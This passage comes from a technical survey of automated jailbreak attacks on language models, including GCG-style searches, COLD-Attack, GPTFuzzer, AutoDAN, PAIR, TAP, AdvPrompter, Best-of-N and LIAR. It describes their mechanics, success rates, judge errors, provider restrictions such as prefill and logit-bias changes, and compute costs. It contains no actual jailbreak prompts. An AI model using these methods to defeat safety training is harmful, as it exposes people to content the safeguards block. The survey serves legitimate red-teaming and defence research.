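The loop proposes, scores, selects and updates suffixes without a person, but it doesn't change the rest of the prompt. Someone has to write a new template when the old one stops working, and templates seem to fail abruptly. Xu, Hu and colleagues found that the attack, which they call LLM-Adaptive and wrongly describe as gradient-based, succeeded at least 91% of the time on six models and at most 5% of the time on the other four, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1-mini. They attribute the low rates to better safety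 training. That may be right, but output probabilities were not available for Claude models when Andriushchenko and colleagues tested them, so their absence could also have contributed.

### COLD-Attack and searches with a proxy model

Yi and colleagues class random search as a gradient-based attack and COLD-Attack as a logits-based one. If attacks are sorted by the access they need, the two should be swapped. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024) present *COLD-Attack* as a white-box attack, and it needs the target's gradients at every step. The logits in its description are adjustable scores that represent the prompt while the program is composing it, with one score for each vocabulary token at each position, and are not the target's output.

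The program combines its aims into a single "energy", which is low for a good prompt:

$$E(\tilde y) = \sum_i \lambda_i E_i(\tilde y).$$

One term is the loss GCG uses, and others reward fluent text, closeness to the original request or the presence of chosen words. The weights $\lambda_i$ balance them. Each step moves the scores $\tilde y$ downhill and adds some random noise $\epsilon$, which helps the search to escape from poor solutions:

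$$\tilde y^{\,n+1} = \tilde y^{\,n} - \eta\,\nabla E(\tilde y^{\,n}) + \epsilon^{\,n}.$$

The method is a continuous relaxation, like GBDA and PEZ, and its result is similarly hard to turn into real tokens. Guo and colleagues do this once, at the end, using a language model to guide the choice of words and keep the text fluent. A run of 2,000 steps on eight drafts took about 20 minutes on a V100, an older Nvidia chip. On Llama 2, the attack succeeded 66% of the time by GPT-4's judgement, compared with 68% for GCG, and its prompts read far more naturally than GCG's. The extra terms also let the attacker ask for a paraphrase of the request instead of a suffix. GCG cannot produce such paraphrases.

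An attacker who lacks the target's gradients can use those of a proxy, an open model that stands in for the target. Yi and colleagues describe two such methods from 2024. The original version of PAL, by Sitawarin and colleagues, runs GCG on the proxy to shortlist promising suffixes and sends only those to the target. It then uses the target's output probabilities to choose the suffix for the next round. The attacker can also fine-tune the proxy on the target's responses to make it more like the target. Hayase and colleagues keep a pool of suffixes, use the proxy to find improved versions of the best one, and return the most successful versions to the pool.

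This requires much less of the proxy than an ordinary transfer attack does. The proxy only has to shortlist candidates better than chance, because the target's scores correct its errors in every round. Most of the computation also runs on the attacker's hardware, so the provider receives fewer queries. But both methods still need scores from the target.

### How providers restricted these signals

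OpenAI made token probabilities available through its API in December 2023, but only for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. This limit did little to stop the random search, because a suitable template usually brings the token the attacker wants into the top 20. Noise in the reported probabilities was a bigger problem, because it can lead the search to keep unhelpful changes or discard helpful ones. The probabilities varied even when Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same prompt 1,000 times with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed.

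Both proxy-guided attacks relied on another feature, logit bias, which lets customers add a constant $b$ to a token's logit to make the token more or less likely. If the reported probabilities include the bias, a customer can lift any token into the top 20 and then calculate its original probability $p$ from the reported one, $p'$:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{-b}\,\frac{p'}{1-p'}.$$

The same trick helped researchers copy part of a model. The final layer of a language model computes all the logits as $z = Wh$, where $h$ is a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers and $W$ is a matrix with a row for every token. Because $h$ is much shorter than $z$, someone with enough complete sets of logits can work out the length of $h$ and most of the information in $W$. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered this layer from two of OpenAI's smaller models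 for less than $20, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. By the time Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote their paper, OpenAI's logit bias no longer affected the reported probabilities. The two proxy-guided attacks no longer worked on OpenAI's models, but Andriushchenko and colleagues' search, which didn't use logit bias, still worked.

Anthropic did not report probabilities in the first place, but it offered prefilling for longer. In mid-2025, its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended prefilling for legitimate uses such as getting answers in a fixed format. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), release notes from Agno, which makes software for building agents. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference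 page for its interface, stated that a request with a partial answer returns an error on models without prefill. Of the older models on the page's list, only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 were due to remain available beyond that month, and Anthropic planned to retire Opus 4.5 in January 2027.

Anthropic has also gradually removed customers' control over sampling. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts a temperature or a top-p value but not both, according to Anthropic's migration guide. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, the service ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, according to the documentation of OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models. Customers can therefore no longer carry out Huang and colleagues' attack on those models by changing the settings.

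After a provider removes one source of scores, they can still leak through other services, such as a fine-tuning interface that reports training losses. These restrictions also do not affect open models, because anyone who runs the weights also runs the software that picks the tokens.

### What an attacker loses when only text comes back

Mostly, the attacker loses the ability to see small improvements. Suppose a change to a suffix doubles the chance of a compliant first token from 0.1% to 0.2%. With score access and little noise, two queries show this. With text alone, the attacker would have to sample answers and count. For the difference to be twice its standard error, each version needs $N$ samples, where

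$$0.001 = 2\sqrt{\frac{0.001+0.002}{N}},$$

which gives $N = 12{,}000$. One comparison thus takes about 24,000 queries, and a search may need thousands of comparisons. If the service always returns the likeliest token, both versions give the same refusal and counting reveals nothing at all. A token-by-token search therefore works poorly through a text-only interface until the suffix is already close to succeeding.

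Using suffixes developed on another model avoids the problem but is unreliable. Andriushchenko and colleagues developed suffixes on GPT-4 and sent them to Claude models with the general template, trying each request several times. The success rate was 98% on Claude 3 Haiku, 100% on Claude 3 Sonnet and 96% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 0% on Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. Prefilling, which Anthropic later withdrew, worked on both of those models.

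Text-only access hinders attacks less when they change the prompt in larger steps. Rewording a whole request can turn a refusal into a partial answer, an improvement the attacker can see in the text. A refusal may also give a reason, which a person or a language model can use to write the next prompt, but a search that only compares numbers cannot.

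## Programs and language models that rewrite prompts, from autumn 2023

Between September and December 2023, four papers presented programs that reword whole prompts. The programs differ mainly in how much human-written text they start from, and later methods start from even less.

### Mutating prompts that people wrote

Fuzzing is a way of testing software by feeding it large numbers of slightly altered inputs until one makes it crash. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to jailbreaks, starting with a pool of 77 templates from the internet. In each round, the program picks a template from the pool, has ChatGPT alter it, inserts a forbidden question and sends the result to the target model. If a judge model classifies the answer as a jailbreak, the program adds the new template to the pool. Otherwise, it discards the template.

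ChatGPT makes five kinds of change: it writes a new template in the same style, merges two templates, adds text at the start, shortens or rephrases. The program also has to choose which template to alter, and so must balance those that have worked against those it has hardly tried. A standard rule gives each template the score

$$\bar r + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}},$$

where $\bar r$ is its average past reward, $n$ the number of times the program has picked it, $N$ the number of rounds so far and $c$ a constant. The second term is large for neglected templates. Yu and colleagues adapted this rule to a family tree of templates, with changes that stop the search from following a single line of descent.

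They tested it on Llama 2 7B with 100 questions and a limit of 50,000 queries. The program tried each new template on all 100 questions, so it could test only 500 templates. The best one worked on 60% of the questions, compared with 20% for the best human template. When the program picked templates at random, its best one worked on 37%.

GPTFuzzer's results depend heavily on the human-written templates it starts from. For 46 of the questions, none of the 77 templates had worked on Llama 2. With the five strongest templates as seeds and up to 500 queries per question, GPTFuzzer got answers to all 46, in an average of 22 queries. With all 77 as seeds, it got answers to 43, in an average of 178. With only the templates that had never worked on Llama 2, it got answers to 21, in an average of 359. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the new templates often share the phrasing and structure of the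 old ones, so the program rarely finds a new kind of attack.

In a separate run, the program searched on three models at once and kept only templates that worked on all three. Yu and colleagues then tried the best five in turn on new questions and other models. For over 90% of the questions, at least one of the five worked on Claude 2. The figure was over 60% for GPT-4 and Bard. Xu, Hu and colleagues found much weaker transfer in their 2026 survey, where GPTFuzzer prompts made for one model succeeded on others only 7.8% of the time. The survey's target models were newer, and its prompts hadn't been selected in the same way for working on several models.

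*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) needs only one human-written prompt, from the DAN family. (The gradient-based AutoDAN of Sicheng Zhu and colleagues is a different method with the same name.) A language model writes variations on the prompt, and a genetic algorithm evolves better ones from them. The algorithm gives each prompt $i$ a fitness score $S_i$, the log-probability that the target model begins its answer with a chosen agreeable opening. This score is GCG's loss with the sign reversed.

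The best prompts pass unchanged into the next generation. The program draws parents for the rest with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}},$$

so higher-scoring prompts have more offspring. Parents exchange sentences, and a language model rewords some of the results. The program also gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, then substitutes high-scoring words for near-synonyms elsewhere.

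The attack by Liu and colleagues doesn't use gradients, but it needs the probability of a whole opening that the model hasn't written. Chat services don't report this, so Liu and colleagues designed the attack for white-box access and ran it on their own copies of open models. An attacker with text-only access has to rely on transfer, using prompts developed on another model. Prompts developed on Llama 2 succeeded on 73% of requests to GPT-3.5, compared with 15% for GCG suffixes.

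On Llama 2 without a system prompt, AutoDAN succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 43% for GCG and 3% for the original DAN prompt. Liu and colleagues also tested the method by adding its parts one at a time. A basic genetic search that started from a plain instruction succeeded 28% of the time. Starting from the human-written prompt instead raised this to 42%, adding rewording by a language model raised it to 58%, and adding the word-level search raised it to 66%. The method did poorly when Llama 2 had a strong system prompt.

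### PAIR: a model that reads the refusals

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) replaces the stock of old jailbreaks with instructions to an attacker model. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, describe the loop:

1. The attacker model writes a candidate prompt for the forbidden request, along with a short assessment of how it improves on earlier attempts.
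2. The target answers the prompt without seeing those attempts.
3. A judge reads the prompt and the answer and decides whether the jailbreak worked.
4. If it did, the program stops. If not, the prompt, answer and verdict go into the attacker model's conversation history, and it writes another prompt.

PAIR runs 30 of these conversations in parallel for up to three rounds each, so it makes at most 90 queries per request. The table shows the results on 100 forbidden requests, with Mixtral, an open model, as the attacker. The average in the third column covers only the requests on which PAIR succeeded, as does the "twenty queries" in the paper's title. The last column also counts the queries used on failed requests. If $s$ is the success rate, $\bar q$ is the average in the third column, and each failed request used all 90 queries, then PAIR makes an average of $\bar q + 90(1-s)/s$ queries for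 each jailbreak it finds.

| Target | Success (%) | Queries, successes only | Queries per jailbreak, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88 | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73 | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51 | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48 | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4 | 56.0 | 2,216 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3 | 13.7 | 2,924 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0 | – | – |

Even the larger figures are far below the 256,000 evaluations GCG used for each request in the same study. PAIR's prompts also read like ordinary text, so a perplexity filter was much less effective against them than against GCG's.

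The loop runs without human involvement, but people wrote the attacker model's instructions. There are three sets, one each for role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority, with sample prompts and explanations of why they might work. The role-play set found 82 of the 88 jailbreaks on Vicuna. In a separate test, removing the samples cut the success rate from 93% to 76%. GPT-3.5 did worse as the attacker than Mixtral or the much smaller Vicuna, perhaps because its own safety training interfered.

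Revising prompts seems to contribute less to PAIR's success than its design suggests. Chao and colleagues found most of their jailbreaks within the first two rounds of a conversation. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, reran PAIR against GPT-3.5 on a different set of requests. It succeeded on 98.8% of the requests with 30 conversations of three rounds each, and on 92.7% with 90 separate first attempts and no revision. The share of individual attempts that worked was 7.2% with revision and 6.5% without. Most of PAIR's success in this test therefore came from its instructions and the number of tries. Xu, Hu and colleagues describe PAIR's changes to the prompt as random, without a clear direction.

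### TAP: branching and pruning

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) extended PAIR into Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). PAIR writes one new version of a prompt at a time in each conversation, while TAP has the attacker model write several versions of each promising prompt and drops the weak ones.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), which extends TAP, describes it as a beam search, a standard procedure that develops several partial solutions at once and keeps only the best. Let $S_t$ be the prompts kept after round $t$, at most $W$ of them. The attacker model writes $b$ new versions of each, or up to $Wb$ candidates. An evaluator model discards those that have wandered off the original request, which leaves a set $\mathcal P$. The target answers these, and the evaluator gives each prompt $p$ a score $r(p)$ from 0 to 10 based on the answer. If none reaches 10, the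 next round starts from

$$S_{t+1} = \text{the } W \text{ prompts in } \mathcal P \text{ with the highest } r(p).$$

On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries to the target, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with 37.7. On GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 94% and PAIR on 78%, and TAP used 60% fewer queries. PAIR's 60% on GPT-4 is higher than the 48% reported in the PAIR paper, which used different requests and a stricter judge. The query counts don't include calls to the evaluator.

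Mehrotra and colleagues also tested the method without each of its additions, branching and pruning. Without branching, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, it stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method's rate, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries. People still write the attacker model's instructions and examples, as in PAIR, and the evaluator's criteria now determine which prompts reach the target.

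### Training a model to write prompts

PAIR and TAP begin again with each forbidden request. A trained attacker model doesn't have to, but the training adds to the fixed cost.

MasterKey, from 2023, fine-tunes a language model to produce jailbreak prompts. Rewriting achieved little by itself in a test by Yu and colleagues, who gave MasterKey's rewriting instructions to an ordinary ChatGPT and had it rewrite the best human template five times. The new versions did about as well as human templates, and succeeded less than 20% of the time on the Llama 2 family. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of feedback from the target model. Their test left out the fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure what MasterKey's training adds.

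Two methods from 2024 take their training data from automated searches. AmpleGCG trains a model on suffixes that GCG has found. AdvPrompter, which Beetham and colleagues describe in more detail, alternates between searching for a good suffix for each request in a training set and training a language model to write those suffixes when given the requests. People supply the requests and the agreeable response openings that define success.

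In the comparison by Beetham and colleagues, AdvPrompter took 22 hours to train and then wrote a suffix in about an eighth of a second, while GCG took about 15 minutes per request. AdvPrompter therefore takes less total time after roughly 88 requests. But averaged over six target models, a single AdvPrompter suffix succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 86% for a single GCG suffix, and AdvPrompter needed 100 suffixes per request to reach 87%. A version trained on Vicuna also succeeded on 62% of requests to GPT-4.1 within 100 tries, so an attacker can train on an open model and use the result against a target with text-only access.

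Reinforcement learning can train the attacker model without examples of good prompts. The model writes a prompt $q$ for a request $x$, the target answers, and a judge turns the answer into a reward $R(x,q)$. Training then makes prompts with high rewards more likely. Beetham and colleagues write the aim as

$$\max_{\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\rho(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,q)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_0),$$

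where $\rho$ is the attacker model and $\rho_0$ the model before training. These are the first two terms of the InstructGPT formula that Wei and colleagues analysed, except that the reward now favours harmful answers and the second term serves to keep the prompts readable. The gradients run only through the attacker model, so the target needs to return nothing but text. JailPO (2024), which trains on preferences between prompts, and Auto-RT (2025), which explores whole attack strategies, are variations on this approach. People no longer write jailbreaks here, but they do decide what earns a reward.

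### Sampling until something works

Best-of-N, from December 2024, also uses no attacker model. A short script randomly changes capitalisation, swaps neighbouring letters and corrupts others, then sends the altered request. If the target refuses, the script makes another random version. People supply a judge and the rules for altering text.

LIAR, which Beetham and colleagues published in March 2026, produces more natural text. It uses GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with no safety training, to continue the forbidden request for up to 30 tokens, then sends the request with this continuation appended. GPT-2 gets no instructions or feedback. Averaged over the same six models, LIAR succeeded on 33% of requests with one try, 60% with ten and 79% with 100.

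If every request had the same 33% chance on each try, ten tries would succeed 98% of the time. The actual growth is slower because requests differ. If request $i$ has chance $p_i$ on each try, the success rate over $m$ requests after $k$ tries is

$$A_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big].$$

Easy requests succeed within the first few tries, and those that remain have a small $p_i$. More tries help as long as $p_i$ is above zero, but each extra try adds less than the one before.

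Beetham and colleagues also prove a bound on how far LIAR falls short of the best possible prompt writer, $\rho^*$:

$$\tilde\Delta \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho_0)}{N-1}.$$

Here $\rho_0$ is GPT-2 and $N$ is the number of tries. The proof replaces each suffix's reward with the logarithm of its rank, where a suffix that beats 99% of GPT-2's other suffixes has rank 0.99. The gap $\tilde\Delta$ is therefore a difference in log-rank rather than in success rate, and although it shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, this does not guarantee eventual success. The result is close to common sense on this scale, because if there are no ties, the best of $N$ random draws has an average log-rank of exactly $-1/N$, so the best of 100 typically lands around the 99th percentile.

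The bound is much looser. Suppose the ideal suffix has 30 tokens and GPT-2 gives each a probability of 1/50. The KL term is then $30\ln 50 \approx 117$, and with 100 tries the bound is about 1.2, over a hundred times the gap of 0.01 from the direct calculation. If GPT-2 can't produce the ideal suffix, the KL term is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the gap. Even the highest-ranked suffix GPT-2 writes will fail if the target refuses the request with all of them.

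Among larger models, LIAR succeeded on 96% of requests to Llama 3.3 70B but only 37% of requests to GPT-4.1 when given 100 tries at each. These figures are probably too high, because the study counts an answer as a success if its first 30 or so tokens contain no refusal phrase, and because a random suffix can change the meaning of the request. On Vicuna 7B, checking the first 150 tokens instead lowered the success rate from 96% to 88%.

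Best-of-N had the lowest average success rate, 18%, of the 13 attacks that Xu, Hu and colleagues ran on ten models. On Llama 3 8B, it used about 29,000 tokens per request, enough for perhaps a hundred tries, so a larger budget would presumably have raised its success rate.

### When the judge is wrong

All of these methods except the unguided rewriting need a judge, or a fixed score in its place, and use it far more often than a single test would. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 answers, about half of which were real jailbreaks. The table shows four of the judges.

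| Judge | Agreement with experts (%) | Failed attempts accepted (%) | Real jailbreaks missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88 | 16 | 7 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 80 | 23 | 16 |
| Llama Guard | 76 | 7 | 47 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, a small classifier | 66 | 4 | 74 |

PAIR's developers chose Llama Guard as the judge because they considered it worse to accept a failed attempt than to miss a real jailbreak. If the judge wrongly accepts an answer, the search stops and the program records a success, though the attacker has nothing of use. If it misses a real jailbreak, the program uses more queries, and the false report of failure steers the attacker model away from a prompt that worked.

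Each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to accept a failed jailbreak by mistake. If a judge accepted 7% of failed attempts at random, it would almost certainly accept at least one over 90 attempts, and PAIR would appear to break every model. But Llama Guard accepted none of the 9,000 answers Claude 2.1 gave in the PAIR experiment. Its errors evidently aren't random, and it rarely mistakes a blunt refusal for a successful jailbreak. Borderline answers are the greater risk. Xu, Hu and colleagues found that language-model judges rely too much on surface cues such as an agreeable opening, and often misjudge harmful content set in fiction. Role-play prompts encourage answers with both features.

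When GPTFuzzer tests a template on 100 questions, it adds the template to its pool if the judge accepts even one answer. Yu and colleagues report that their judge accepts 2.7% of failed attempts. If those errors were independent, a useless template would get into the pool about 94% of the time, and the program could then generate new templates from it. The template's low average reward would at least make the program pick it less often.

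Yu and colleagues labelled 7,700 answers by hand to train and test this judge. It agreed with their labels 96% of the time, more often than GPT-4 did. But the test answers came from the same 77 templates and the same model, ChatGPT, as the training answers. The judge may be less accurate during the search, which produces new templates and attacks other models.

TAP's evaluator can also discard a prompt that would have worked, and because the target never receives that prompt, nobody discovers the error. With reinforcement learning, the attacker model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. For example, the model trained by Nasr and colleagues raised its score by repeating a string.

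A better judge uses more tokens, which matters when the loop calls it at every step. In tests by Xu, Hu and colleagues, success rates measured by Llama Guard differed from human ratings by 8.3 percentage points. A panel of cooperating model judges came within 0.34 points but used 18 times as many tokens. An attacker can use the judge that needs fewer tokens during the search and check the final answers more carefully, as Mehrotra and colleagues did by reading TAP's results themselves. This removes false successes from the count but can't recover prompts that a poor judge wrongly rejected during the search.

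### The families that dominate published work

Xu, Hu and colleagues list 34 attacks published since 2023. Nine rely on gradients or probabilities, including Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN. Eight rely on strategies that people designed, often with a language model filling in the wording. Six, including PAIR and TAP, have a language model do most of the writing. Five are conversational attacks, which later reasoning models can plan by themselves. GPTFuzzer is the only entry in its class.

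Xu, Hu and colleagues explain why each family of attacks is popular. A search can use probabilities to identify exactly which changes help. Human strategies exploit all these models' tendency to follow instructions. Attacker models produce many varied prompts with little manual effort. Most of the listed attacks also work with text-only access, and changing whole prompts takes fewer tries than changing single tokens.

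The list counts methods in papers, so it reflects what researchers publish, not what attackers use. A popular family is not necessarily effective, either. Across the ten models, released between 2023 and 2025, PAIR averaged a 50% success rate and GPTFuzzer 52%. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, PAIR succeeded 14% of the time and GPTFuzzer 1%. ReNeLLM had the highest average, 67%. It uses a language model to reword the request and place it inside scenarios that people devised. It succeeded on 80% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet but on none to Qwen2.5-Max, where PAIR succeeded on 48%.

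## Putting the costs on one scale, 2024 to 2026

Researchers have measured the resources that attacks use in queries, optimisation steps, tokens and minutes. None of these units shows whether 30 PAIR queries use more or fewer resources than 500 GCG steps. Chu and colleagues timed a wide range of attacks on the same hardware in 2024, and a Toronto group converted the resource use of three attacks into arithmetic operations in 2026. Both comparisons depend heavily on what the researchers counted as a success.

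### Seventeen attacks timed on eight models

*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, the earlier version of the study by Chu and colleagues, covers 17 attacks, eight models and 160 forbidden questions, ten from each of 16 categories. The models include Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. Newer models have replaced all of them, so the success rates are now historical.

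The table uses the study's own families. Runtimes are minutes for all 160 questions, and prompt lengths are averages in tokens.

| Family | Average ASR | Runtime | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, no attack | 0.41 | – | 15 |
| Human-based | 0.41–0.57 | Counted as zero | 677 |
| Obfuscation-based, except DrAttack | 0.12–0.28 | Counted as zero | 38 for translation into Zulu |
| DrAttack, which splits up the request | 0.62 | 492 | Not stated |
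| Heuristic-based | 0.55–0.85 | 338–699 | Over 300 |
| Feedback-based | 0.45–0.64 | 578–2,162 | Shorter than heuristic-based |
| Fine-tuning-based | 0.34–0.52 | 1,324 for AdvPrompter | Over 300 for MasterKey |
| Sampling settings | 0.68 | 341 | 15 |

The random search guided by log-probabilities had the highest average, 0.85, and took 513 minutes. Adding DeepSeek-V3 in the 2025 version of the study raised that average to 0.87. Chu and colleagues allowed the search only 50 changes per question, whereas its developers allowed up to 10,000. The human-written templates it starts from therefore probably account for much of its high average.

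GCG took the longest, at 2,162 minutes (about 36 hours), and had an average success rate of 0.57. Varying the sampling settings took less than a sixth of that time and succeeded more often, although it had fifty attempts per question.

The averages for hand-written prompts combine very different results across models. A well-known persona prompt called AIM succeeded on 99% of questions to Vicuna and on none to Llama 3. Hand-written prompts also usually cost more to send than a plain question, because most providers charge by the token and these prompts are 677 tokens long, about 46 times the length of the question alone.

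Prompts that descend from known jailbreaks also stop working quickly. Chu and colleagues repeated their tests on GPT-3.5 every two weeks. An update in February 2024 stopped the hand-written prompts and most of the obfuscated ones, while GPTFuzzer, PAIR and TAP remained fairly effective. A small classifier that screens prompts had a similar effect, reducing the log-probability search's success rate to zero while PAIR and TAP remained largely effective. The runtimes don't include the work of replacing a prompt after such a change.

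### How much the attacks added to plain questions

Plain questions succeeded 41% of the time across the eight models. Chu and colleagues ran AdvPrompter only on the five open models, where plain questions succeeded 40% of the time. AdvPrompter succeeded 34% of the time, so it was no improvement over plain questions. On the same five models, GCG raised the success rate by about 17 percentage points.

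Runtime per additional answer is a more useful measure. GCG took about 78 minutes for each net additional answer on the five open models, and the log-probability search took about 10 minutes.

The attacks got the models to answer more of the questions that they usually refused but fewer of those that they usually answered, and the net gain combines both effects. Without an attack, the models answered 86% of the questions about political campaigning, 88% of those about impersonation and 94% of those about hiding the use of AI. Averaged over all 17 attacks, these rates fell to 67%, 61% and 64%. The rate rose from 6% to 38% for hate and harassment and from 8% to 34% for terrorist content. A test set with more questions that models answer without an attack would make every attack look worse.

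Chu and colleagues suggest that the Llama models reject the jailbreak wording as well as the harmful question, which would explain part of the loss. GPT-3.5 behaved similarly in late 2023.

### When training an attacker model pays off

AdvPrompter and GCG illustrate the trade-off between fixed and marginal cost. AdvPrompter's 1,324 minutes include about 40 minutes for writing the 160 prompts. Training therefore took about 1,284 minutes, and each prompt a quarter of a minute. GCG needed no training but took $2{,}162/160 \approx 13.5$ minutes per prompt. For $n$ requests, the two take equally long when

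$$1{,}284 + 0.25n = 13.5n,$$

which gives $n \approx 97$. For the 160 questions in the test, AdvPrompter was faster by almost 14 hours.

The break-even point is about 88 requests in the timings by Beetham and colleagues, which come from different hardware and models. Such close agreement is partly luck, because the break-even point for individual models in the test by Chu and colleagues ranges from about 73 requests on Llama 3.1 to 245 on ChatGLM3, where GCG ran more than three times as fast as on Llama 3.1.

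The calculation treats every prompt as equally good. Per successful answer, GCG takes $13.5/0.57 \approx 24$ minutes, and AdvPrompter takes less total time only after about 164 requests. Even this overstates AdvPrompter's advantage, since plain questions would have produced more answers with no training. Its poor result may be specific to this test, because Chu and colleagues built it on a very small model and trained it on AdvBench, whose requests differ from those in their test. AdvPrompter did better in the comparison by Beetham and colleagues, especially with many tries.

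The example also assumes that GCG runs from scratch for every request. With a universal suffix, GCG too would have a high fixed cost and a low marginal cost. The example does not include the time people spent preparing training data or getting the software to run.

### Counting operations instead of minutes

The time an attack takes depends on the chip, the software and, for attacks that call hosted models, internet traffic. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications a computer performs. A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2NL$ FLOPs to process $L$ tokens. Working back through the model to get gradients adds about twice that many. A TFLOP is $10^{12}$ operations.

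They apply this to three attacks. The template attack picks at random from eight of the hand-written strategies that Wei and colleagues tested. Each try requires an answer from the target model and a verdict from the judge:

$$c_{\text{template}} = 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J.$$

$N_M$ and $N_J$ are the sizes of the target and the judge, $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the length of the answer, and $L_J$ is the length of the judge's input. PAIR adds the attacker model, which has $N_A$ parameters and processes $L_A$ tokens:

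$$c_{\text{PAIR}} = c_{\text{template}} + 2N_A L_A.$$

In this version of GCG, each step scores 128 candidate suffixes instead of 512:

$$c_{\text{GCG}} = (128+3)\cdot 2N_M L_{\text{opt}} + c_{\text{template}}.$$

$L_{\text{opt}}$ is the length of the request plus its suffix. The 3 stands for the gradient computation, including a 50% allowance for GCG's extra operations on tokens.

Each attack gets up to ten steps per request and stops at the first success. Ehghaghi and colleagues calculate the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within $\lambda$ steps, $\hat R(\lambda)$, and the average computing used per request under that limit, $\bar C(\lambda)$. They plot $\hat R(\lambda)$ against $\bar C(\lambda)$ as $\lambda$ rises to get a risk-compute curve.

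Suppose an attack is run on four requests. It succeeds on the first at step 1, on the second at step 2 and on the third at step 4, and it never succeeds on the fourth. With a limit of one step, the risk is 25% and the attack takes an average of one step per request. With a limit of two, the risk is 50% and the average is $(1+2+2+2)/4 = 1.75$ steps.

The main summary figure is the computing needed to reach 50% risk, which is 1.75 steps in this example:

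$$C_{@0.5} = \min_\lambda\{\bar C(\lambda) : \hat R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\}.$$

This figure is the computing used per request attempted. At exactly 50% risk, each successful answer takes twice as much. A second figure, average efficiency, divides the area under the curve by the computing used at the ten-step limit. It can distinguish between attacks that never reach 50% risk.

### Checking the formulas against the results

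For an 8-billion-parameter target, the formulas give much larger numbers than the paper's results. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, also has 8 billion parameters. Ehghaghi and colleagues state typical lengths of 180–320 tokens for answers, 1,800–2,200 for the judge's input and 80–120 for a request with its suffix. With values near the middle of each range, one template try costs

$$2(8\times10^9)(250) + 2(8\times10^9)(2{,}000) = 4 + 32 = 36 \text{ TFLOPs},$$

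and one GCG step costs

$$131\cdot 2(8\times10^9)(100) + 36\times10^{12} \approx 246 \text{ TFLOPs}.$$

The paper does not state the length of the attacker model's text. If it is 1,000 tokens, PAIR's 7-billion-parameter attacker adds 14 TFLOPs, bringing the total to 50 TFLOPs.

The natural comparison is the base version of Tulu 3 8B, an open model not yet trained to refuse requests. The paper's results table gives 9.2 TFLOPs to reach 50% risk with templates and 59.3 with GCG. The reported totals are only about a quarter of the compute that a single step should take. Stopping early can't explain the difference, because every request needs at least one full step.

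The judge may account for part of the gap. According to the paper's appendix, the software cuts the request and answer to a combined 2,500 characters before the judge reads them. Even with the judge's instructions added, that seems too short to reach 1,800 tokens. But a shorter judge input can't explain the GCG figure. Even if the judge and the answer used no compute, 59.3 TFLOPs would be enough to score suffixed requests of only 28 tokens, well below the stated 80–120.

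The ratios look more reliable than the absolute totals, which are doubtful. GCG costs 6.4 times as much as templates in the reported results and 6.8 times as much when calculated from the formulas, so the comparisons below may be roughly right.

By the formulas, the judge uses almost 90% of the compute in a template try. An attacker who read the answers personally, or used a much smaller judge, would need only about the 4 TFLOPs that the target uses.

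### Training stages, model size and transfer

The next table gives the TFLOPs needed to reach 50% risk on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets. Tulu 3's developers published a version after each stage of training: supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that software can check.

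| Target | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 9.2 (1.00) | 11.2 (1.00) | 59.3 (1.00) |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 52.4 (0.50) | Not reached (0.42) | Not reached (0.31) |
| After preference optimisation | 40.9 (0.67) | 79.9 (0.75) | 521.2 (0.52) |
| After RLVR | 25.7 (0.90) | 72.4 (0.79) | 503.6 (0.54) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.2 (0.99) | 15.5 (0.99) | 20.0 (0.99) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.4 (0.98) | 33.9 (0.97) | 173.7 (0.81) |
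| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8 (0.94) | 38.9 (0.97) | 399.7 (0.73) |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.2 (0.86) | 31.3 (0.98) | Not reached (0.36) |
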